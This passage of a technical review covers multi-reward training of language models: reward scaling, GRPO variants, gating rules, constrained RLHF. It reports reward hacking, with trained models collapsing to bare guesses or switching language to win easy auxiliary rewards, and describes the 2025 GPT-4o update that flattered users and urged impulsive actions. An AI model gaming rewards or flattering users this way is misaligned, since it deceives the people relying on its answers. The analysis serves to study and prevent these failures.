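The image generator SDXL, after training with CaPO, produced images that beat the original model's 61.2% of the time on general preference, 54.6% on fidelity to the prompt and 79.2% on aesthetics, as scored by the three reward models used in training. DPO with the same method of choosing pairs reached 58.1% on general preference and 78.6% on aesthetics. CaPO raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.59 on GenEval, a separate test of whether images contain the requested objects. Human raters preferred CaPO's images to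 the original SDXL's 54.5% of the time and to those of an existing DPO-trained model 52.0% of the time. The 52.0% is compatible with a tie, given 200 prompts and five raters for each.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of calibration. The closest comparison is with IPO, which uses the same kind of loss but with a fixed margin. CaPO did better than IPO on general preference (61.2% against 57.8%), but this shows the value of graded targets, which raw rewards would also provide.

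### Learning the weights from overall choices

A developer who can't interpret the units of each reward can estimate the relative weights from people's choices between complete responses. Suppose people care equally about true helpfulness, $r_1$, and true harmlessness, $r_2$, and the fitted rewards are $s_1 = 2r_1$ and $s_2 = 0.5r_2$. Their overall preference is then $r_1 + r_2 = 0.5s_1 + 2s_2$. Fitting weights to their choices would recover the ratio 1:4, which corrects for the scales even if the developer doesn't know them.

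Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, do this for individual users. They model a choice as a Bradley–Terry comparison of weighted rewards divided by a temperature. Multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so they require the weights to sum to 1. They then use the estimated weights to average networks trained on separate rewards, as in rewarded soups. With 100 choices from each simulated user, this weighted average beat an equal average in 92% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77% on image captions and 64% on stories. The same language models simulated the users' choices and judged the results, so the test shows that the weights capture those models' preferences.

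ArmoRM, the reward model that predicts 19 ratings, also learns its weights from overall preferences. The weights are non-negative and vary with the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the part of the model that predicts the ratings, then used a Bradley–Terry loss to train the network that sets the weights. The loss includes a learned scaling factor, so the weighted ratings do not have to match the scale of the preference data.

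Absolute ratings have a zero and a unit, unlike rewards fitted to comparisons. To merge datasets, Wang, Xiong and colleagues converted scales such as 0–4 and 1–10 to the range from 0 to 1, and counted "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. This aligns the ends of the scales but not what the ratings mean, so ArmoRM keeps similar ratings from different datasets separate and uses the network to weight them. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some annotators use only part of a rating scale, while others spread their ratings widely or start from a different baseline.

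ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The Bradley–Terry model that supplied its underlying network scored 83.6. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat questions and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not compare the learned weights with fixed ones, so the gain may come partly from the rating data or the correction for verbosity. They also did not train a policy on ArmoRM's scores, so they did not test its resistance to over-optimisation.

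Weights that vary by prompt can produce policies that are dominated on average, for the same reason that noise scales can when they vary by prompt. This is a fault only if people value a point of reward equally on every prompt. If a point of harmlessness matters more when a user asks about explosives, the simple average is the wrong measure.

### When the ranking itself is wrong

Standardisation, the log-sigmoid and win rates all preserve each reward model's ranking of the responses to a prompt. If a reward model scores a worse response above a better one, the worse response still scores higher after the transformation. Training on that reward alone then raises the probability of the worse response relative to the better one. A flatter transformation makes this shift smaller but can't reverse it.

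Best-of-$n$ sampling on one reward doesn't benefit even from the flattening, because it uses only the order of the scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that best-of-$n$ sampling can do worse than random selection if the size of the errors depends on the true reward. Suppose half of the responses have a true reward of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half have a true reward of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 requires an error of 10 standard deviations in the first group but only 3 in the second. For large $n$, the winner almost always comes from the second group, so its average true reward approaches 0, compared with 0.5 for a random response.

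When several rewards are summed, applying the log-sigmoid to each one first limits the damage from overrating. If a response's true margin is 1 on each objective, overrating one of them by 10 adds only 0.31 to the transformed sum. But underrating one by 10 subtracts 8.69, so a reward model that wrongly penalises good responses on one objective can effectively rule them out, even if they score well on the others.

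Learned weights can correct an error that another reward measures. In the earlier example of a helpfulness model that favours long answers, adding half the brevity score recovers true helpfulness exactly. ArmoRM's subtraction of verbosity would do the same, because true helpfulness and brevity are independent in that example. Where good answers need more detail, removing the correlation with length would also remove some real quality. Neither method can correct an error that no other reward measures.

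Calibration on the starting policy's responses may also become inaccurate as the policy changes. Fu and colleagues found that the preferences implied by their reward model agreed well with the judge's win rates before over-optimisation began.

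## How one reward crowds out another during training

Training can improve one reward but not another even when the developer has chosen sensible weights. This can happen because the learned rewards differ in scale, or because the training algorithm cancels the weights when it compares responses to turn rewards into updates.

GRPO, as described earlier, compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. Developers with several rewards usually add them up first, so that response $y_j$ has the reward $R(y_j) = \sum_i R_i(y_j)$. Its advantage is then

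$$A_j = \frac{R(y_j) - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{sd}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

### The reward with the widest spread

How much each reward influences the advantage depends on how much it varies. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that in a large group

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma_i\, \sigma},$$

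where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ and $\sigma$ that of the sum. The numerator is the covariance of $R_i$ with the sum, and standardising the sum doesn't change its correlations. For uncorrelated rewards the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$.

In the earlier example, inconsistent labels halved the scale of the harmlessness reward and consistent labels doubled that of the helpfulness reward. If the true rewards are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1, the fitted rewards have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.97 with helpfulness and 0.24 with harmlessness. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not cause this imbalance, because the same formula holds for Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division.

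MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately and then adds:

$$A_j^{\mathrm{MO}} = \sum_i \frac{R_i(y_j) - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{sd}(R_i)}.$$

Standardising each reward within each group of responses removes the arbitrary constants and scales of Bradley–Terry rewards, even if these differ from prompt to prompt. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards.

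MO-GRPO's normalisation also removes some real information. If responses to one prompt differ by 2 points of helpfulness and responses to another differ by 0.1, both sets of scores end up with the same spread. If eight responses are equally harmless and the scorer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, MO-GRPO scales up that noise until it affects the update as much as real differences in helpfulness do.

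Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They used two rewards, a readability formula and BLEURT, which is a learned measure of translation accuracy. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' translations with those of the starting model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Win rate against the starting model |
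|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Readability varied more than accuracy, so GRPO mostly optimised readability. The model avoided difficult Japanese words by replying in English. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the starting model and 5.6% for MO-GRPO. A large penalty for the wrong language cut GRPO's wrong-language outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0% with the same penalty. Most of the damage therefore came from replying in the wrong language, which a developer who noticed it could penalise directly. Using fixed means and standard deviations, measured once on older data, also prevented the problem.

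Two other tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to. In a simulated choice among 50 options, MO-GRPO learned faster than GRPO, but all three rewards ranked the options identically by expected value, so no objective had to give way to another. GRPO was slower because random noise in one reward drowned out the signal in the others. The test closest to preference training combined a learned reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's average score on the reward model from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO finished at 5.28 and 0.42, almost where it began. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two opposed rewards, but no independent judge compared the answers.

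### Different successes, the same signal

Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum also has a drawback. Suppose a group contains only two responses, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for being brief. The table lists the advantages under the two methods, with the first response's advantage listed first.

| First response | Second response | Sum, then standardise | Standardise, then sum |
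|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Correct only | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Neither | Correct and brief | −1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Correct only | Correct and brief | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Correct only | Brief only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first three rows, GRPO gives the second response the same advantage whether it earns one point or both, because a larger gap also means a larger standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loss of detail makes training less accurate and sometimes unstable. Its method standardises each reward within the group, as MO-GRPO does, adds the results with any weights the developer wants, and then standardises the total across the batch of prompts. The last step keeps the size of the updates steady as the number of rewards grows.

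The bottom row shows a limit of both methods, which give a correct long answer and a wrong short one the same value. With only two responses, standardising cannot separate them. With equal weights, the standardised values also cancel for three responses when two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, because each reward equals one minus the other. Liu and colleagues, however, suggest that their method does better in this case.

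On a tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76.3%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so GDPO's gain may come as much from the rescaling that Ichihara and colleagues studied as from the finer signal.

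The mathematics task used two rewards with the same range, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps. On a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

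Liu and colleagues then paid the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows the larger model's results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

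The condition raised accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO, but only the combination in the last row was more accurate than the starting model. AIME has few problems, so differences of this size are uncertain. On the four other sets of mathematics problems, the same combination was at least as accurate as the starting model, and its responses exceeded the limit far less often.

### A model in which the easier reward wins

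Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that an easy reward can completely displace a hard one. In their model, a policy chooses among three actions and receives two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward is for what matters most, such as correctness, and the auxiliary reward is for an extra, such as brevity. With correctness and brevity as the rewards, the three actions correspond roughly to a useless reply, a quick guess and a full solution.

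| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quick guess | $\eta$ | 0 | $1 - \eta$ | 0 |
| Full solution | $\eta$ | $(1 - \eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1 - \eta)(1 - \rho)$ |

The compatibility $\eta$ is the probability that a response earns both rewards. The success rate $\rho$ is the probability that a full solution earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both. The guess always earns the auxiliary reward, but a solution sometimes earns nothing.

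The theorem has the following premises:

- The combined reward treats the two rewards symmetrically, never falls when either rises, and is higher for one success than for none.
- Both $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1.
- The policy can set the probabilities of the three actions freely, and each starts above zero.
- Every update equals the average GRPO update at the current policy, with no sampling error.

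Under these premises, the probability of the quick guess tends to 1 whatever the starting probabilities, even if the full solution is initially much more likely.

The proof compares the two actions outcome by outcome. With probability $\eta$, both earn both rewards. Otherwise, the guess always earns one reward, while the solution earns one with probability $\rho$ and none with probability $1 - \rho$. In this pairing, the guess therefore earns at least as many rewards as the solution, and sometimes more. Raising one response's reward while the rest of the group stays the same can't lower its standardised advantage, so the guess has the higher average advantage at every policy. An action's update is also proportional to how often the policy chooses it, so the solution can gain probability relative to the guess at first if it is the more common of the two. Once the useless reply has almost disappeared,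 though, the advantages of the two remaining actions average zero, so the guess's must be positive and the solution's negative.

Now let $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The guess earns both rewards 10% of the time and only the auxiliary one 90% of the time, so its expected sum is 1.10. The solution earns both 10% of the time, only the primary one 81% and neither 9%, for an expected sum of 1.01. Suppose the true reward is 0.9 times the primary reward plus 0.1 times the auxiliary one. Then

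$$\text{guess: } 0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19, \qquad \text{solution: } 0.9 \times 0.91 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.83.$$

During training, the policy converges on the action worth 0.19 and stops choosing the one worth 0.83. Li and colleagues call this multi-reward hacking. The sum and the true reward form a hackable pair, and in this case the policy that maximises the sum is the one that loses true reward.

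This is consistent with the theorems on weighted sums. The guess has expected rewards of (0.10, 1) and the solution (0.91, 0.10), so both are Pareto-optimal, and a weighted sum prefers the guess whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight exceeds 0.9. Equal weights give a ratio of 1, while the true reward has a ratio of 0.11. A developer who trains on the plain sum has therefore picked the wrong point on the Pareto front, though guessing would be correct if people valued the two rewards equally. The theorem shows how small the imbalance can be. The expected sums differ by $(1 - \eta)(1 - \rho)$, which is only 0.09 in the example, but this difference fully determines the outcome.

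A small difference makes the takeover slow. In a calculation with eight responses per group, a step size of 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, the guess took 10,235 updates to reach a probability of 99%. With other settings, it took about a million. Real training may stop long before the limit the theorem describes.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

One correction is to train with the weights people want. In the model, this works under exact policy gradient, which follows the slope of the expected reward. The policy settles on the full solution whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below $\rho$. Dr. GRPO has the same threshold.

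GRPO can erase the weight a developer gives a reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group of responses. Suppose a prompt is hard and none of eight responses is correct, but two are brief. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the rewards are 0.1 for those two and 0 for the other six, which gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. Lowering the weight to 0.001 leaves these advantages unchanged. On prompts like this one, GRPO rewards brevity just as strongly whatever positive weight the developer has given it.

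Li and colleagues computed the largest safe ratio of reward weights under GRPO when no response can earn both rewards. This ratio depends on the starting policy and the success rate.

| Success rate $\rho$ | Exact policy gradient or Dr. GRPO | GRPO, solution common at first | GRPO, guess common at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
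| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

In the last cell, even a ratio of one to a thousand led to guessing. Training data mixes easy and hard prompts, so a ratio that is safe on average may be unsafe on the hard ones. The table also suggests combining Dr. GRPO with unequal weights, but the experiments tested it only with equal weights. By the paper's analysis, a ratio of 0.11 with Dr. GRPO would be safe on every prompt with a success rate above 0.11.

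Standardising each reward separately can make the problem worse. Suppose six of eight responses are correct and long, one is wrong and short, and one is wrong and long.

| Response | GRPO on the sum | MO-GRPO | GRPO with gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long (six) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Wrong, brief (one) | 0.38 | 0.91 | −1.73 |
| Wrong, long (one) | −2.65 | −2.11 | −1.73 |

Standardising gives a success more weight when it is rare in the group. Brevity is the rare success here, so MO-GRPO gives the wrong brief answer more than four times the advantage of a correct one. The same effect raises the advantage of correct answers when they are rare, which is why the theorem does not cover MO-GRPO. In the model with $\rho = 0.9$ and eight responses per group, MO-GRPO can preserve a policy's existing preference for full solutions only if the compatibility is above 0.18.

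The last column uses a rule called trust-anchored gating, which pays the auxiliary reward only when the primary one is satisfied:

$$f(R_P, R_A) = R_P\, \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, a response scores 1 for earning both rewards, 0.5 for the primary one alone and 0 otherwise, so a short wrong answer scores the same as a long wrong one. In the worked example, the guess has a value of 0.10 and the solution 0.505. The rule is close to the conditional length reward that Liu and colleagues had used, but Li and colleagues add a proof that GRPO converges on the full solution under it for every positive $\lambda$, provided that $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1. The proof doesn't depend on the true reward, however, so gating selects the primary action even when people would prefer the other.

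### Correctness and brevity on language models

Li and colleagues tested these predictions by training language models on mathematics problems for 500 steps, with responses capped at 512 tokens. The primary reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The auxiliary reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens in one experiment, and 1 for a negative final answer in another. Rewarding negative answers was a deliberate grading flaw, since the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of problems. The table gives Qwen3-4B's pass@4, the probability that at least one of four attempts at a new problem is correct.

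| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity | Average length | Pass@4 with negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Equal sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.212 | 9 | 0.039 |
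| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

When a reward for brevity was added, models trained with every method except gating gave bare guesses of about nine tokens. Gating kept most of the accuracy and shortened responses by 44% compared with training on correctness alone. The guesses were still more accurate than the starting model's answers, but that model averaged 497 tokens under a cap of 512 and was probably cut off on most problems, so the fair comparison is with training on correctness alone.

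On this model, reweighting worked for the reward for negative answers but not for the brevity reward. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it failed for negative answers as well. With auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5, nearly all answers became negative, and single-attempt accuracy fell to 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.31 when correctness was the only reward. A weight that is safe for one model can therefore be unsafe for another.

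The lower-of-two rule gives no reward for brevity alone, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Training under this rule collapsed because long correct answers also got no reward, which made an occasional lucky guess the easiest way to get any. Gating, by contrast, gives a long correct answer half credit.

The Lagrangian run adjusted the weight on brevity during training so that at least half of the responses would be brief. Once more than half were, the weight dropped to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The model kept guessing even then, because a policy that almost never writes out a solution has no successful solutions to learn from. The run used Li and colleagues' own adaptation of an earlier constrained method. Setting a minimum for correctness instead of brevity might have worked better.

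Similar failures occurred in programming tasks with an auxiliary reward for fast execution. Training on an equally weighted sum of the two rewards lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, while gating gave 0.595 and faster programs. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, an equally weighted sum of rewards for correctness and negative answers looked harmless for most of the run. A short trial would therefore have missed the later collapse in accuracy to 0.044, compared with 0.708 when training on correctness alone.

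Gating also has side effects. After gated training, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were both brief and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone, even though the gating rule gave such responses no credit. The model apparently learned to be brief even on problems it could not solve. Changing $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference to accuracy.

The main runs had no KL penalty, which matters when comparing them with preference training. The appendix reports results for the equal sum with two penalty strengths. With a coefficient of 0.01, Qwen3-4B still collapsed to guessing, with a single-attempt accuracy of 0.203. With a coefficient of 1, it learned almost nothing and finished at 0.054, compared with 0.049 at the start. Li and colleagues tried no values between these two, though a useful setting might exist in that hundredfold range.

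### How far the result reaches

All the auxiliary rewards in these experiments are simple rules that the researchers added, not models fitted to human judgements, and each measures exactly what it is meant to measure. The brevity reward has no model error, but training still ruined the policy because the reward's weight was too high. Crowding out is therefore a separate problem from over-optimisation of a flawed reward model, and fixing the reward models would not remove it.

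The 200-token threshold is also strict. Liu and colleagues allowed 4,000 tokens, a limit nearly all responses met after training, and correctness fell temporarily instead of collapsing. In terms of the model, their two rewards were more compatible, which weakens the incentive to guess.

Learned rewards also lack the clear successes and failures that the proofs depend on. They are continuous, and their arbitrary zero point affects this form of gating as it does the threshold rule discussed earlier. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model gives a response a primary reward of −1. With $\lambda = 1$, the rule gives −0.5 if the response is long and −1 if it is brief, so it penalises brevity. A developer would have to calibrate the score before using this rule.

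Gating also requires one reward that should take priority. Correctness usually should take priority over brevity, but it isn't obvious whether helpfulness or harmlessness should come first, and Li and colleagues leave problems with several primary rewards to future work. To choose the priority automatically, they train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that exploiting a reward usually requires behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows. They selected correctness this way in every test. On Qwen3-4B, training on brevity alone moved the policy 4.2 times as far as training on correctness alone.

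However, a small divergence from the starting model is weak evidence that a reward is important. In the three-action model, the divergence after full training on one reward is $-\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$, where $a$ is the action with the highest reward, so the method prioritises the reward whose highest-scoring action was already the most common. If the starting model is almost always polite, a reward for politeness would barely change it, and the method could prioritise politeness over correctness.

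### Predicting which reward will fall

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a condition that applies to any bounded reward and any way of combining rewards into a score $s$. They call it cross-objective interference when training improves some objectives while others get worse. Consider one small training step that multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\varepsilon s}$ and renormalises. The expected reward on objective $m$ changes by

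$$\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}(r_m, s)\big]$$

plus terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. To see why, write the new expected reward for one prompt as $\mathbb{E}[r_m e^{\varepsilon s}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\varepsilon s}]$. Its derivative at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $\mathbb{E}[r_m s] - \mathbb{E}[r_m]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$, the covariance. An objective therefore improves if the responses that score well overall also tend to do well on that objective, and declines if they tend to do badly. For a weighted sum the covariance is $\sum_j w_j \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$, so an objective can decline despite its positive weight if it conflicts strongly enough with the others.

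The covariance depends on the current policy and can change sign during training. In the three-action example, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, the covariance between an action's expected primary reward and its expected sum is 0.21. Useless replies earn nothing on either reward, so removing them raises both. Once they are gone, let $p$ be the probability of the quick guess. The covariance becomes

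$$p(1 - p)(0.10 - 0.91)(1.10 - 1.01) = -0.073\, p(1 - p).$$

Eventually, the model can increase the competing reward only by replacing solutions with guesses, and the primary reward starts to fall. Early improvement on every reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the improvement will last.

The law concerns a single step of an idealised update. Lu and Jiang extend it to algorithms that clip their updates, such as PPO and GRPO, as long as clipping removes little enough of the update. They also compared nine ways of combining objectives, including a plain weighted sum, a smoothed Chebyshev method, a Lagrangian method, minimum-norm gradients and the changing weights that Lu, Wang and colleagues had proposed. They trained models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy.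 On Qwen3-1.7B, under the same procedure, only the weighted sum had this effect, and seven other methods improved all three objectives.

The ninth method, PAMA, failed to learn on either model. One would expect this if most responses fall short on at least one reward, since PAMA then makes no update. The difference between the two models is harder to explain. Lu and Jiang suggest that training stalls more easily when a model gives little probability to the best response, but their analysis gives sufficient conditions for good convergence and doesn't prove that this caused the failures.

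The COVER method tracks the covariance between each reward and the weight that the algorithm places on each response. If the covariance for an objective falls below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight. Otherwise it trains on the ordinary weighted sum of rewards. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy under the weighted sum fell by 0.149 from its peak and finished at 0.358. Under COVER, it fell by 0.101 and finished at 0.435. On programming problems, COVER reduced the drop from 0.141 to 0.090.

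A floor on covariance could also prevent some of the dominated policies described earlier. In the example of a helpfulness model that favours long answers, the covariance of brevity with the weighted score is $w_2 - 0.5\, w_1$, where $w_1$ is the weight on helpfulness and $w_2$ is the weight on brevity. This covariance is negative when $w_1$ exceeds two thirds, the same range in which the trained policy is dominated in true rewards. Requiring the covariance to be at least zero would therefore exclude all of those policies. This works because a program measures brevity exactly. The covariance law also holds for true rewards, but if an objective's reward model is flawed, its true reward may be declining while its measured covariance is positive.

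### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has reported a failure of this general kind in GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It released an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

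OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy on 29 April, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum. In a fuller account on 2 May, quoted in part in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

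The evidence that the added reward caused the sycophancy is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that in combination they may have contributed to the sycophancy. It is therefore unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the added reward.

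The explanation is at least arithmetically plausible. When an algorithm standardises the sum of its rewards, adding one weakens the others even if their weights stay the same. A single reward has a correlation of 1 with the advantage, and adding an uncorrelated reward with the same spread lowers that correlation to 0.71. A modest shift in influence can then reverse the direction of training. Suppose each unit of flattery lowers the primary reward by 1 point and raises the feedback reward by 2. Flattery lowers the weighted sum if feedback has less than a third of the total weight, and raises it if feedback has more. Tests with feedback below a third of the weight would have found no increase in flattery.

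## Stopping each reward at the point where it ceases to help

A developer who trains on a single learned reward can limit over-optimisation by stopping early. With several rewards, a stopping time that suits one may be too early or too late for another. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) propose holding each reward at its own proxy point, the value beyond which raising it lowers the true reward. They describe their study as the first of over-optimisation in rewards with several components.

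### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. They used two rewards. The first, METEOR, measures how closely the model's line matches the one a person wrote, counting synonyms as well as exact words. The second, an intent score, is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

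The team used the average of six other text measures in place of the true reward. Three measured overlap with the person's line, and three measured variety and length. The team chose them because their average fell when training pushed either reward too far. The experiment can therefore test remedies for over-optimisation, but it doesn't show how often it happens. No person judged the results, and neither reward was a model fitted to human preferences.

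The team found each reward's proxy point by training on that reward alone, without a KL penalty, and noting where the evaluation score began to fall. They then fitted a surface to the pooled measurements from these runs to predict the evaluation score from both rewards. The surface peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, a different pair of values from the separate proxy points.

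The two answers can differ because training on one reward also moves the other. Suppose the true reward is

$$(2s_1 - s_1^2) + (2s_2 - s_2^2),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the average proxy rewards. The best values are $s_1 = s_2 = 1$. If training on the first proxy also raises the second by half as much, the true reward peaks at $s_1 = 1.2$, because gains from the second proxy hide the harm from the first. If training on the first proxy lowers the second by half as much, the peak comes at 0.4. A developer who measured each proxy separately would set both thresholds too high in one case and far too low in the other.

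The fitted surface is uncertain. Moskovitz and colleagues used a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has 66 coefficients, and fitted it only to data from runs that trained on one reward at a time. As they point out, the highest point is a prediction, and no run had reached it.

### From thresholds to multipliers

Let $\hat J_i(\pi)$ be the policy's average proxy reward on objective $i$ and $\theta_i$ its proxy point. One version of the method looks for the policy closest to the starting policy that reaches every proxy point:

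$$\max_\pi\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat J_i(\pi) \ge \theta_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The Lagrangian turns the constraints into terms of the objective, each with an adjustable weight $\mu_i \ge 0$ called a multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \mu) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sum_i \mu_i \big(\hat J_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big).$$

Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and the multipliers to lower it. With a step size $\alpha$, the update for a multiplier is

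$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \mu_i + \alpha\,(\theta_i - \hat J_i(\pi))\big\}.$$

If the intent score is 0.44 and its threshold is 0.48, the multiplier rises by 0.04 with a step size of 1. Once the score passes the threshold, the multiplier shrinks. Many developers already adjust the KL coefficient in a similar way, raising it when the divergence exceeds a target and lowering it when the divergence is below it.

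In a second version, the policy must hit each proxy point exactly. The multiplier can then become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down. The earlier reward model that favours short answers, with $s_1 = r_1 + 0.5\,r_2$ and $s_2 = r_2$, shows the difference when the thresholds are 2 for helpfulness and 0 for brevity.

| Constraints | Multipliers | Proxy rewards | True rewards | KL divergence |
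|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least the threshold | (1.6, 0) | (2, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 |
| Exactly the threshold | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |

With minimum values, brevity rises to 0.8 because optimising the helpfulness reward also increases it. The exact version reaches a point on the true front that no positive weights could reach at that KL divergence. It is better if answers shorter than the threshold are harmful, but otherwise it reduces brevity without any benefit.

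Moskovitz and colleagues kept each weight between 0 and 1 when a reward had to reach a minimum value, and between −1 and 1 when it had to match an exact value, because noisy scores made the multipliers unstable. They also used little momentum when updating the multipliers, because with more momentum a weight stayed high long after the policy had met the constraint.

### Results on the dialogue task

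The team compared these two versions with three other methods.

| Method | What training maximises | Requirement on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum, with a limit on KL divergence | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the rewards to their proxy points | None |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum | At most the proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting policy | At least the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting policy | Exactly the proxy point |

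μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Under μ-PPO, the intent score continued to rise past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO kept both rewards below their proxy points but did worse, and its multipliers could swing widely during training. To make the comparison fair, the team chose the weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten trial runs each, the same number they used to find the proxy points.

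PPO-SAT may have been a weak baseline. The formula that Moskovitz and colleagues suggest for it penalises the squared distance between a reward and its proxy point before any averaging. Each response's intent score is either 0 or 1, so with a proxy point of 0.48 the penalty is 0.23 for a score of 0 and 0.27 for a score of 1. Training on this formula would therefore favour responses with the wrong intent.

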